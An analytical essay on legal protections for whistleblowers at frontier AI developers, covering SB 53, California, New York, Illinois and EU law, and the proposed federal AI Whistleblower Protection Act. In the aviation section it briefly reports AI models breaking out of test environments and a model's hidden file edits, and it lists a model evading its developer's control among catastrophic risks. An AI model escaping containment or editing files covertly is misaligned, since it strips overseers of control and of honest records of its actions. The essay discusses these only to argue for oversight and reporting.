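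An engineer who anonymously reports that a filter has been turned off may not stay anonymous for long. If six people could see the setting and one of them had recently asked a manager about it, the team can guess who sent the report. If the engineer is told a month later that the matter is "under review", that update may satisfy the law even if the filter is still off.

Reporting internally could also work very well. A senior safety researcher might read the report and restore the filter the same morning, which no outside authority could do. But the public might never learn that the company's description had been false for several weeks.

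The engineer could instead report outside the company, to California's attorney general. The case would be unusually strong, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The engineer can report a violation of law without having to show that dozens of people might die.

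The first delay could come at the hotline, where somebody has to recognise that a complaint about a software setting involves AI law. The official who takes it on needs to know which records to request, and the filter will probably stay off while that person learns. When the attorney general's office contacts the company, it may restore the filter within minutes and argue that it was only running a short test. An investigator would then need the logs to show how long the filter was off and who approved turning it off.

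The engineer might hear nothing during all of this. Investigators often have good reasons to keep quiet, but to the engineer, a secret investigation looks the same as no investigation. Some people would give up, and others would call a journalist.

The engineer can use both routes. An internal report is the quickest way to get the filter back on, while an outside report is more likely to establish whether the company misled the public. With a danger this serious, the engineer should probably report internally at once, speak to a lawyer the same day, and go to the attorney general if the filter is still off a few days later. An engineer with good reason to expect retaliation or destruction of evidence might sensibly go to the attorney general before reporting internally.

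### Lessons from aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

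Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use the system. They give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof that they reported, and adds the account to a public database. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can deal with it.

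NASA can't punish anyone, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to admit it.

AI developers have near misses too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models break out of test environments in 2026. If an engineer at the first company had been able to send a confidential report to a neutral body, the others might have checked their own tests sooner. Such a body could also collect reports of events that fall well below SB 53's threshold, such as Claude Mythos Preview's hidden file edits.

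Other parts of the aviation system would be hard to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands who fly similar aircraft. But only a few companies build frontier models, and perhaps a dozen people know about a particular failure, so removing the names wouldn't conceal much. The public database is another problem, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone else's model do the same. An AI version would probably have to share full reports only with developers and trusted evaluators, and publish short summaries after a delay.

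Pilots mostly report their own mistakes, so the FAA can reward them by waiving a penalty. An engineer who reports an employer's decision usually faces no penalty that a regulator could waive, and leniency from the regulator wouldn't stop the employer from firing them. A separate law protects people in aviation who accuse their employers, but it has worked slowly. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower whose retaliation complaint took federal investigators nearly four years.

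A NASA-style system would therefore suit an engineer who accidentally left a test computer connected to the internet and wanted other companies to avoid the same mistake. It would do much less for the engineer who found the filter switched off, because that engineer needs someone with the power to turn it back on.

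## What existing law protects

Someone who reports a concern through one of these channels can still lose their job unless a law forbids the employer to retaliate. Protection depends on who the person is, what they report, whom they tell and how good their grounds are, and a disclosure that fails any one of these conditions gets none. For example, a law that covers only employees does not protect a contractor who gives the right official solid proof of a crime. If the company retaliates against someone the law does protect, how much the law helps them depends on the remedy a court can order.

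### Why federal law leaves most AI staff out

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one subject at a time. LawAI lists separate statutes for railway workers, food company employees and workers who complain about workplace safety, each with its own remedies. None of them deals with AI. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of serious public danger, but only those made by government employees.

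Employees of AI companies can sometimes report a concern under a law written for another purpose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Luskin (2025) notes in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that these employees may report to members of Congress as well as to federal agencies, and that they can win back pay with interest. Google's and Microsoft's staff have had this protection for years, and Anthropic's should have gained it when the company listed in November. But the law helps only if the company misled investors, as does the SEC's rule against silencing agreements.

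Where no statute applies, a dismissed employee can ask a court to rule that the firing violated public policy. Judges commonly accept some of these claims, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict which ones. Staff who want to know whether they are protected before they speak therefore have to look to state law.

### California's general whistleblower law

Most people who build frontier models work in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. Its wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023). Employees may report a suspected breach of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals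 a violation.

Several provisions are especially relevant at AI companies. The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company can't argue that a safety researcher who reported a problem was only doing routine work. It forbids punishing someone because the employer thinks they may disclose something, which would help a researcher whom managers wrongly suspect of planning a report. It protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which matters in the Bay Area, where, as LawAI observes, both partners in a couple often work in AI.

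An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the contributing-factor test. They can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, normally within a year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. If the employer acted against the employee within 90 days of the report, a related section presumes in the employee's favour unless the company rebuts the presumption. The employee can win reinstatement, lost wages and legal fees. A separate civil penalty, paid to the employee, is at most $10,000 per violation, which is about what the average OpenAI employee received in stock every two and a half days in 2025.

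The section does not protect contractors, or employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Its exception for trade secrets also lets an employer act against an employee who breaches their confidentiality. A developer could argue that an unpublished test result is a trade secret and that it fired the employee for revealing it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act would shield the employee from a lawsuit over a confidential report to the government, but not from dismissal. A court might refuse to read the exception so widely, because doing so could leave employees with almost no protection at a company whose work is mostly secret. An employee can lower the risk by reporting the violation without the technical details.

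### SB 53's protection for safety staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) filled part of this gap. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection also covers reports of violations of the act's publication and reporting duties.

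The act covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it's unclear how many people that includes. Read narrowly, the definition covers a few specialists in catastrophic risk. But the whistleblower chapter counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it causes any loss of property, and LawAI points out that everyone who works on information security might therefore qualify. (For companies' own incident reports, such access counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt.) Until a court chooses between these readings, cautious employees will probably assume the narrow one.

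The danger they report must reach the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
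- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some serious harms. LawAI notes that a cyberattack of any scale doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out. The list of weapons leaves out conventional explosives, so it doesn't cover expert help with them. Hundreds of deaths caused by a model in separate accidents over a year might not count either, because no single accident would reach the threshold.

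The threshold also concerns the size of the harm rather than its probability. A report about a near-certain accident that would kill exactly 50 people doesn't qualify. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, but a report about it qualifies only if 1% is a "material" risk, and the act doesn't define "material".

Covered employees need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, while Luskin expects companies to dispute every term in the definition. Both may be right, since the employee needs no proof, but does need good grounds to believe something unusually specific. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees may use on a good-faith belief alone. LawAI warns that if the company identifies and punishes an employee for using it, the employee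 has a claim under SB 53 only if they also had reasonable cause.

The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee able to deal with the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether the act means California's attorney general or the federal one. The ambiguity probably makes no difference, because covered employees may use California's hotline and the US attorney general would count as a federal authority.

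The remedies are stronger than those definitions might suggest. An employee who shows reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated can get a court order before trial, such as one for temporary reinstatement. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, whereas section 1102.5 covers only rules, regulations and policies. SB 53's whistleblower section has no exception for trade secrets.

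### New duties that any employee can report

SB 53 did more for most staff by changing what section 1102.5 covers. The older section protects reports of broken statutes, and SB 53 turned several voluntary practices into statutory duties. As LawAI explains, any employee can therefore report that a developer has:

- broken its own safety framework, or changed it materially without publishing a justification (large developers only);
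- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk;
- released a new model without the required report;
- failed to report a critical safety incident on time.

The employee doesn't have to work on safety. A salesperson who learned that the company had publicly claimed to have run a test it never ran could tell the attorney general or any other government agency.

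An employee who knows about a critical safety incident, and has reasonable cause to think the company didn't report it, may report the failure to the state. LawAI thinks this has a useful side effect, because a company that wants to avoid unnecessary employee reports has a reason to tell its staff when it has filed one itself.

This protection depends on the company's duties, so an employee can't use it to report the company for breaking a commitment it avoided making. The act also applies only to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and few companies publish that figure. In January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The list has surely grown since, but some employees may have to find out how much computing their employer used before they can rely on the act.

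### The September amendments

According to the San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, until legislators amended the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee noted that removing contractors left outside auditors and red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, without protection.

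Some early supporters were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk met the act's threshold. The Public Press compared the act with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that they protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard.

SB 53 protects reports of a *danger*, so the comparison is wrong to show it as giving no protection before harm occurs. Most kinds of critical safety incident listed in the act do involve actual harm, but the list determines which employees the act covers, not what they may report.

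Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that protecting too many people would lead more of them to abuse the law, and that developers worried about their trade secrets and about public disputes with whistleblowers. These are fair worries about public disclosure, but SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or within the company, so adding contractors to the final text would not have protected them for disclosing secrets to the press.

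Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it "a very bold new step" because it covers unsafe practices that break no law. He told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved, so the public doesn't know who asked for which change.

Luskin also objects that the act excludes risks from lawful federal activity, although the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health. This exclusion could matter because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Another complaint of Luskin's is that the act doesn't spell out back pay or damages, which invites more litigation. But the act leaves California's other remedies in place, and Luskin thinks an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal may serve AI employees better, since it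 has no 50-person threshold.

The amendments do the most harm where section 1102.5 can't make up for them. Neither law protects a contractor who tests models for biological risks, or an ordinary engineer who finds a grave danger that the company never promised to prevent.

### Fears of a layoff shield

Other critics think SB 53 protects employees too strongly. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill passed, warns that an employee who expects to lose their job could file a whistleblower claim, get an injunction on thin evidence and delay the dismissal for months. The company might then pay to settle a weak case. The writer, who admits to not being a labour lawyer, proposes requiring evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, discouraging bad claims with a bond or the risk of paying costs, and speeding up appeals.

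A company violates SB 53 if it punishes someone *for* a protected disclosure, so an employee seeking a court order has to give the judge some reason to connect the punishment to the disclosure. The order can't stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. Employees who report under section 1102.5 can seek similar orders, so SB 53 mostly extended an existing remedy to new kinds of report.

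Still, reasonable cause is an easy standard to meet, and a developer faces a real risk if it can't remove a careless employee who has access to model weights. A judge could reduce that risk by ordering the company to keep paying the employee without restoring their access.

*Out of Control* also calls the anonymous reporting process a "discovery goldmine" for lawyers. Directors must receive regular briefings on the reports, and plaintiffs in unrelated suits could use those briefings to show that the board knew about a problem. The paper predicts that directors will respond with box-ticking, and proposes shielding the reports under legal privilege. The briefings would help some plaintiffs, but directors who fix a problem after a warning also create a record that helps their own defense. Privilege could also hide the reports from a dismissed employee who must prove that managers knew about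 the disclosure.

Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that existing law already protected AI whistleblowers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a California law on unsafe working conditions. Sarbanes-Oxley is about fraud and the California law is about hazards at work, so neither covers dangers to the public. The groups' objection that "specific and substantial danger" is subjective was stronger, since researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. But New York and Illinois apply almost the same phrase to employers in every industry.

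### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. Public bodies expressly include members of Congress and their staff, but it is unclear whether SB 53 covers reports to them.

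But before going to a public body, the person normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is serious and imminent, or if they reasonably believe that the company will destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

Whistleblowers in New York have two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial. They can win reinstatement, lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful or malicious, punitive damages. The rules on proof are less favourable to them, since the law has no contributing-factor test and gives the employer a defence if it acted on other grounds. A court may also make an employee who brings a baseless case pay the employer's legal fees.

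New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 had its own protections for employees and contractors, but a later State Senate bill repealed and replaced that text. No section heading in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions whistleblowers, and the Public Press reports that the state will rely on section 740.

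RAISE should still help insiders indirectly, as SB 53 does. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), large developers must comply with their published frameworks, so staff will be able to report a breach as a violation of law without having to show any danger. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them, and more detailed promises would give employees more to report.

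Illinois sets a more lenient standard for the employee's belief. Its Whistleblower Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, according to LawAI. The state's new law on frontier developers, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An employee who discovered that managers had blocked an audit might then be able to report a legal violation as well as a danger.

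### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's 2019 directive covers a much wider range of people than any of these American laws. It protects employees, contractors, directors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true at the time of the report.

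They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They may also go public if the authority doesn't act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public faces an imminent danger. None of the American laws described here protects disclosures to the press. Once the whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify what it did. A contract can't waive these rights, and revealing a trade secret is lawful if it was necessary to expose the breach.

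The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act added breaches of its own rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, but the main delay was for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for the article on whistleblowing. A breach can include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, so employees have some room to report a danger that legislators didn't foresee, though less than under New York's law.

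A directive works through national laws, so remedies differ between countries. It also gives little protection to most people who build frontier models, because American law governs their contracts.

### One engineer under each law

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it widely. An engineer who builds office software and has no safety duties sees from the logs that hundreds of colleagues started using a model four days before its test. The model later passes the test and harms nobody. The engineer tells a manager, gets no answer and writes to California's attorney general. Three weeks later, the company fires the engineer.

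If the engineer works in California, section 1102.5 should protect the report. The company broke its framework, SB 53 makes that a violation of state law, and the attorney general's office is a government agency. The engineer had reasonable cause, having read the promise and seen the logs. The violation was skipping the promised order of events, so it doesn't matter that the model was harmless. Because the dismissal came within 90 days, the law presumes in the engineer's favour. The company's best reply would be that it had another reason to fire the engineer, or that the logs were a trade secret.

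SB 53's own whistleblower section probably doesn't apply, because the engineer isn't responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The other laws give mixed results if we move the engineer to a place where each applies and have them report to a suitable authority there:

| Law | Does it cover the engineer? | Does it cover the report? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes, because breaking the framework violates SB 53 | Protected |
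| California, SB 53's own section | Probably not | Yes | Probably unprotected |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Unclear in 2026; yes from January 2027, under RAISE | Uncertain now, protected from 2027 |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes, if the engineer believed in good faith that the danger was substantial and specific | Uncertain |
| EU directive | Yes, under an EU contract | Only if skipping the test breached the AI Act | Uncertain |
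| Federal law | Only at a listed company | Only if the company misled shareholders | Probably unprotected |

The outcome under New York law is unclear for 2026 because a four-day delay before a test that the model passed may not count as a substantial danger. The engineer could argue that section 740 covers violations of any "state" statute, including California's, but a court would have to accept that reading. In Europe, the AI Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the EU market, but this one was still in internal use.

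Small changes to the facts can change the legal result. If the company had made its promise only in an internal memo, the engineer in California would have no violation of the framework to report, though the company might still have violated SB 53 if it had publicly claimed to run the test before anyone used the model. A contractor who sent the same report would be protected by section 740 but not by section 1102.5.

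### Signs of use

Outsiders can't easily tell how often insiders have relied on SB 53. California exempts covered employees' reports to the attorney general from public records requests, and a company that settles a retaliation claim has little reason to announce it. A court would normally take much longer than two months to rule on dismissals as recent as those at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

The attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information about these reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. The figures will cover only reports that employees make under SB 53's own section, so they might not include an engineer outside the safety team who reported a breach of the company's framework under section 1102.5.

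## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill before Congress would protect the contractors and ordinary engineers whom California's laws leave unprotected. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, one from each party, sponsored a companion bill in the House. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call it the first federal legislation written specifically for people inside AI companies who raise safety concerns. They want Congress to pass it but suggest about a dozen changes.

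### Whom and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to almost any business that pays them for work, regardless of its computing power or revenue, so it would include a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as OpenAI.

These people could report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI, whether or not it breaks a law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about espionage at OpenAI was this kind of report, but he says he sent it to the board. The bill protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" with authority to deal with the problem, so a court would have to decide whether a director works for the company.

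The other is an "AI violation", which covers two things. The first is any violation of federal law related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. Read literally, that could include failing to pay overtime to employees working on a training run. The second is a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

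The Act would protect a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong, provided the belief was reasonable. Luskin describes the standard as good faith in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, but the bill's text is stricter, since a sincere belief can be unreasonable.

The bill protects people who report outside the company to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. This resolves the doubt SB 53 left about reports to Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not protect disclosures to a journalist, a watchdog group or an outside evaluator, so it would not have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

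The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law, so a company might argue that an engineer who attached unpublished test results to such a warning had acted unlawfully. A judge might well reject that argument, because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but adding a sentence to the bill that grants immunity would spare the engineer the risk.

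### Remedies, deadlines and contracts

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the person could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows its procedure and its contributing-factor test from the aviation law under which Boeing's John Barnett waited nearly four years, so the option of going to court after 180 days is valuable.

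A whistleblower who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees.

The deadlines for suing are ambiguous. Nobody may sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after they knew, or should have known, the important facts, and in no case after ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean whichever of the first two periods ends later, but those words are not in the bill. Suppose a company fires an engineer on 1 January 2027 and the engineer knows the reason that day. The engineer would have until January 2030 to sue on a literal reading, and until January 2033 on theirs. A good argument for their reading is that the ten-year limit would never matter if the six-year limit always applied.

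The much shorter deadline for complaining to the Secretary may matter more, because employees must complain before they can sue. The bill does not set this deadline itself, but it adopts the procedures of the aviation law, which allows 90 days. An employee who relied on having six years could lose the claim in the first few months.

No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not require arbitration or mediation first. Under OpenAI's 2024 exit release, departing staff gave up retaliation claims and accepted arbitration. The bill would have overridden both terms for the whistleblowers it covered.

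### A failure to respond to danger

Grassley's bill uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard as the Whistleblower Protection Act for government employees, but it also requires that the report concern the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger.

Gitau and colleagues want the condition removed. They say that it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that the bill doesn't define "appropriate response", so employees and their lawyers could wait years for the courts to settle what the term means. They also argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

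The last two objections are somewhat overstated. The bill protects people who report conduct they *reasonably believe* is a violation, so a fired employee would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. If a company responded to a finding about biological weapons by adding a warning message, an engineer could reasonably think that wasn't enough, whatever the company called it.

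The condition also has a sensible purpose. Safety teams at frontier developers routinely find dangerous capabilities in their models, and this is a large part of their job. If danger alone were enough, a tester who sent an agency a result that the company had already published and guarded against would have made a protected disclosure. The condition directs attention to how the company responded to the danger, which is also what an agency would need to investigate.

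But the condition that the company must have failed to respond to the danger creates a problem of timing. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen, tells a manager that afternoon and is fired on Tuesday. The company had only just heard of the danger, so it had not yet failed to respond, and the tester might have no protection despite doing what a good employee should. The condition also works badly where a company restricts information, since a junior engineer may know about a danger without being able to find out how executives dealt with it.

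Congress could fix this and keep the condition's purpose by making the condition an alternative. The bill would then protect a report of a substantial and specific danger that the person reasonably believes the company doesn't know about, or of a failure to respond to one that it does know about. Gitau and colleagues propose simply deleting the condition, which would make the text shorter. Deletion would still be better than leaving the text alone, because a few unnecessary reports to officials do much less harm than a tester's silence about a pathogen.

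### Proposals to widen the bill

**State law.** The bill's first branch covers only violations of federal law, although California, New York and Illinois have done more than Congress to regulate frontier AI. The bill would probably not protect the office-software engineer who saw colleagues using a model before its promised test, since the developer broke a state law and the model turned out to be harmless. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws and name state regulators among the recipients of reports. California already protects employees who report such violations, so the main beneficiaries would be contractors. The drawback is that federal officials would have to interpret a growing collection of state AI laws, some untested in court, to decide who had a federal claim.

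The bill provides for double back pay but doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think a whistleblower could probably recover vested equity, but that recovery of unvested equity is uncertain. They note that in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages. They also cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for a year out of work would be roughly $480,000–620,000, close to what the engineer had lost. Doubling would therefore roughly replace the median engineer's lost equity, but leave nothing to punish the company. Senior staff with rapidly appreciating shares would recover a much smaller share of their losses.

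An explicit reference to equity would fix that, but courts would have to value shares that nobody can freely trade. Doubling that value could also produce very large awards. A researcher with $5 million in shares due to vest during the case could claim $10 million, which would encourage weak claims as well as strong ones.

**Contracts that deter reports.** Even with the ban on waivers, a company could use an unenforceable clause to frighten staff into silence. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a rule, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, that would forbid employers to impose an agreement that people "could reasonably" read as restricting protected reports. Companies would have to revise many standard documents, but adding one paragraph would usually be enough.

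The ban in Grassley's bill on contracts that restrict whistleblowing would be hard to enforce. The SEC can act against such contracts directly, whereas the bill relies on complaints from people who have suffered retaliation. Unless an agency had the power to penalise companies, employers could ignore the ban at little risk.

**Penalties.** Gitau and colleagues would let the Secretary of Labor fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is $200 million, two hundred times SB 53's maximum. A board would take a fine of that size seriously, but it would be a lot of money for one dismissal, especially if the evidence were evenly balanced. It would also give a political appointee considerable leverage over companies the government may like or dislike for other reasons.

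They also propose criminal penalties of up to a year in prison for an individual who deliberately retaliates, or up to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The bill exists largely to protect such disclosures, so the aggravated offence would be the usual one in AI safety cases. Managers might respond by refusing to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern.

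Gitau and colleagues would amend the bill to copy California's presumption of retaliation, which applies when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the employee's report. This would help employees who can't see the company's messages, but safety researchers raise concerns so often that the presumption would apply to almost every dismissal of one. The amendment would also add less to this bill, which already has the contributing-factor test, than to a law without it.

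**Public disclosure.** Gitau and colleagues would protect someone who goes to the press or the public if earlier reports brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, or if the person reasonably believes the danger is serious and imminent. They admit that American law has no precedent for this, although the EU's directive has a similar rule. The protection would not cover disclosures of classified information.

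Another proposed exception would cover people who reasonably believe that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. This is too broad because many employees reasonably fear retaliation, so it could let a large share of them skip the regulator. A clause limited to imminent danger and failed reports would be easier to defend, particularly if it excluded technical details that could help an attacker.

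Some smaller proposals may matter just as much to the people they affect. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal can force them to leave the country, and double back pay several years later would do little to help. Gitau and colleagues would grant such a whistleblower work authorisation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. They would also let courts order temporary relief before the case ends, as SB 53 already does, and protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

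### A researcher at an outside evaluator

Outside evaluators see things that an ordinary contractor may not, but developers often give them access through unpaid partnerships. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill does not protect these unpaid researchers from the developer. The bill's text supports this conclusion, though it does protect such researchers from some other people.

A researcher at a non-profit like METR might test an unreleased model whose safeguards are easy to get around and find that it gives real help with a biological weapon. If the developer then announced that independent testing had found no serious danger and released the model, the researcher might write to a member of Congress.

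The subject of the report should qualify, because the danger is substantial and specific and misreporting it is not an appropriate response. Congress is a permitted recipient. But the bill restrains only an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays the individual for work, and the developer does not pay this researcher.

The non-profit pays the researcher, so it may not fire them for the report. The bill protects reports to an authority even when the violation is not the employer's own. This protection is useful because a small organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill may be tempted to fire an employee who endangers that goodwill. For internal reports, the researcher would be protected when telling a supervisor at the non-profit, but not when warning the developer's head of safety, who works for a different organisation.

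| What happens to the researcher | Bill as introduced | With the proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit fires them | Protected | Protected |
| The developer ends their access | Unprotected | Probably protected |
| The developer gets the non-profit to take them off the project | Protected against the non-profit only | Probably protected against both |
| The developer sues them for breaking the access agreement | Probably unprotected | Probably protected |

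The amendment would cover anyone to whom a company had given access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. It would also count an organisation as an employer if it can influence the person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays them.

Congress has dealt with similar gaps before. A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections were narrower in practice than their drafters intended. Gitau and colleagues recount that Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained after the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the protections to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of a listed company's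 contractors.

Those precedents involved people doing paid work somewhere in the chain. An unpaid evaluator has no back pay for a court to double, so the obvious remedy would be to order the developer to restore access. Developers mostly grant access voluntarily, and some might respond by signing fewer agreements. The proposed wording would also reach well beyond evaluators. Anthropic gave "early access customers" a model before announcing it, and a bank testing such a model for writing code would seem to qualify too.

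Congress could reduce both problems by limiting the protection to people who test for safety and by requiring large developers to admit independent evaluators, so that developers could not stop admitting them. Neither these measures nor the amendment would do much for researchers who test public models uninvited. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can suspend these researchers' accounts or sue them under its terms of service.

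### Reasons for and against passing it

Supporters emphasise that the bill would place little burden on companies. As Bullock and Arnold explain, it requires no tests, filings or licences, and a company complies by not punishing people for lawful reports. Their argument would be weaker if Congress adopted all the amendments, especially the penalties. Grassley said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that too many people who work in AI feel unable to speak up, and that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. National security hawks also have reason to support the bill, because it protects people who warn about stolen models.

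Bullock and Arnold also cite the SEC, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, as evidence that insiders remain useful even in a closely regulated industry. The SEC's record is reasonable support for listening to insiders, but Grassley's bill may produce fewer reports because it doesn't offer rewards as the SEC does.

By mid-2025, almost no one in industry had openly opposed the bill. Its House sponsor, Obernolte, was also leading an effort to stop states from regulating AI, so support for the bill isn't limited to people who want strict rules. Critics' objections to SB 53, including the fear that employees would use it to avoid layoffs, apply more strongly to this bill because it covers far more employers and sets no minimum number of victims.

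Trade secrets are a more serious concern. An engineer could take sensitive material to any of 535 members of Congress, and few of their offices can securely store details of a model's weaknesses. Protecting only reports to a secure government office, as LawAI suggests, would help, but if that office failed to act, the whistleblower would have no other protected way to report. It might be better to keep protecting reports to Congress while sending technical files to the secure office.

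### Progress in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to Cassidy in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, though Grassley's original bill already did so.

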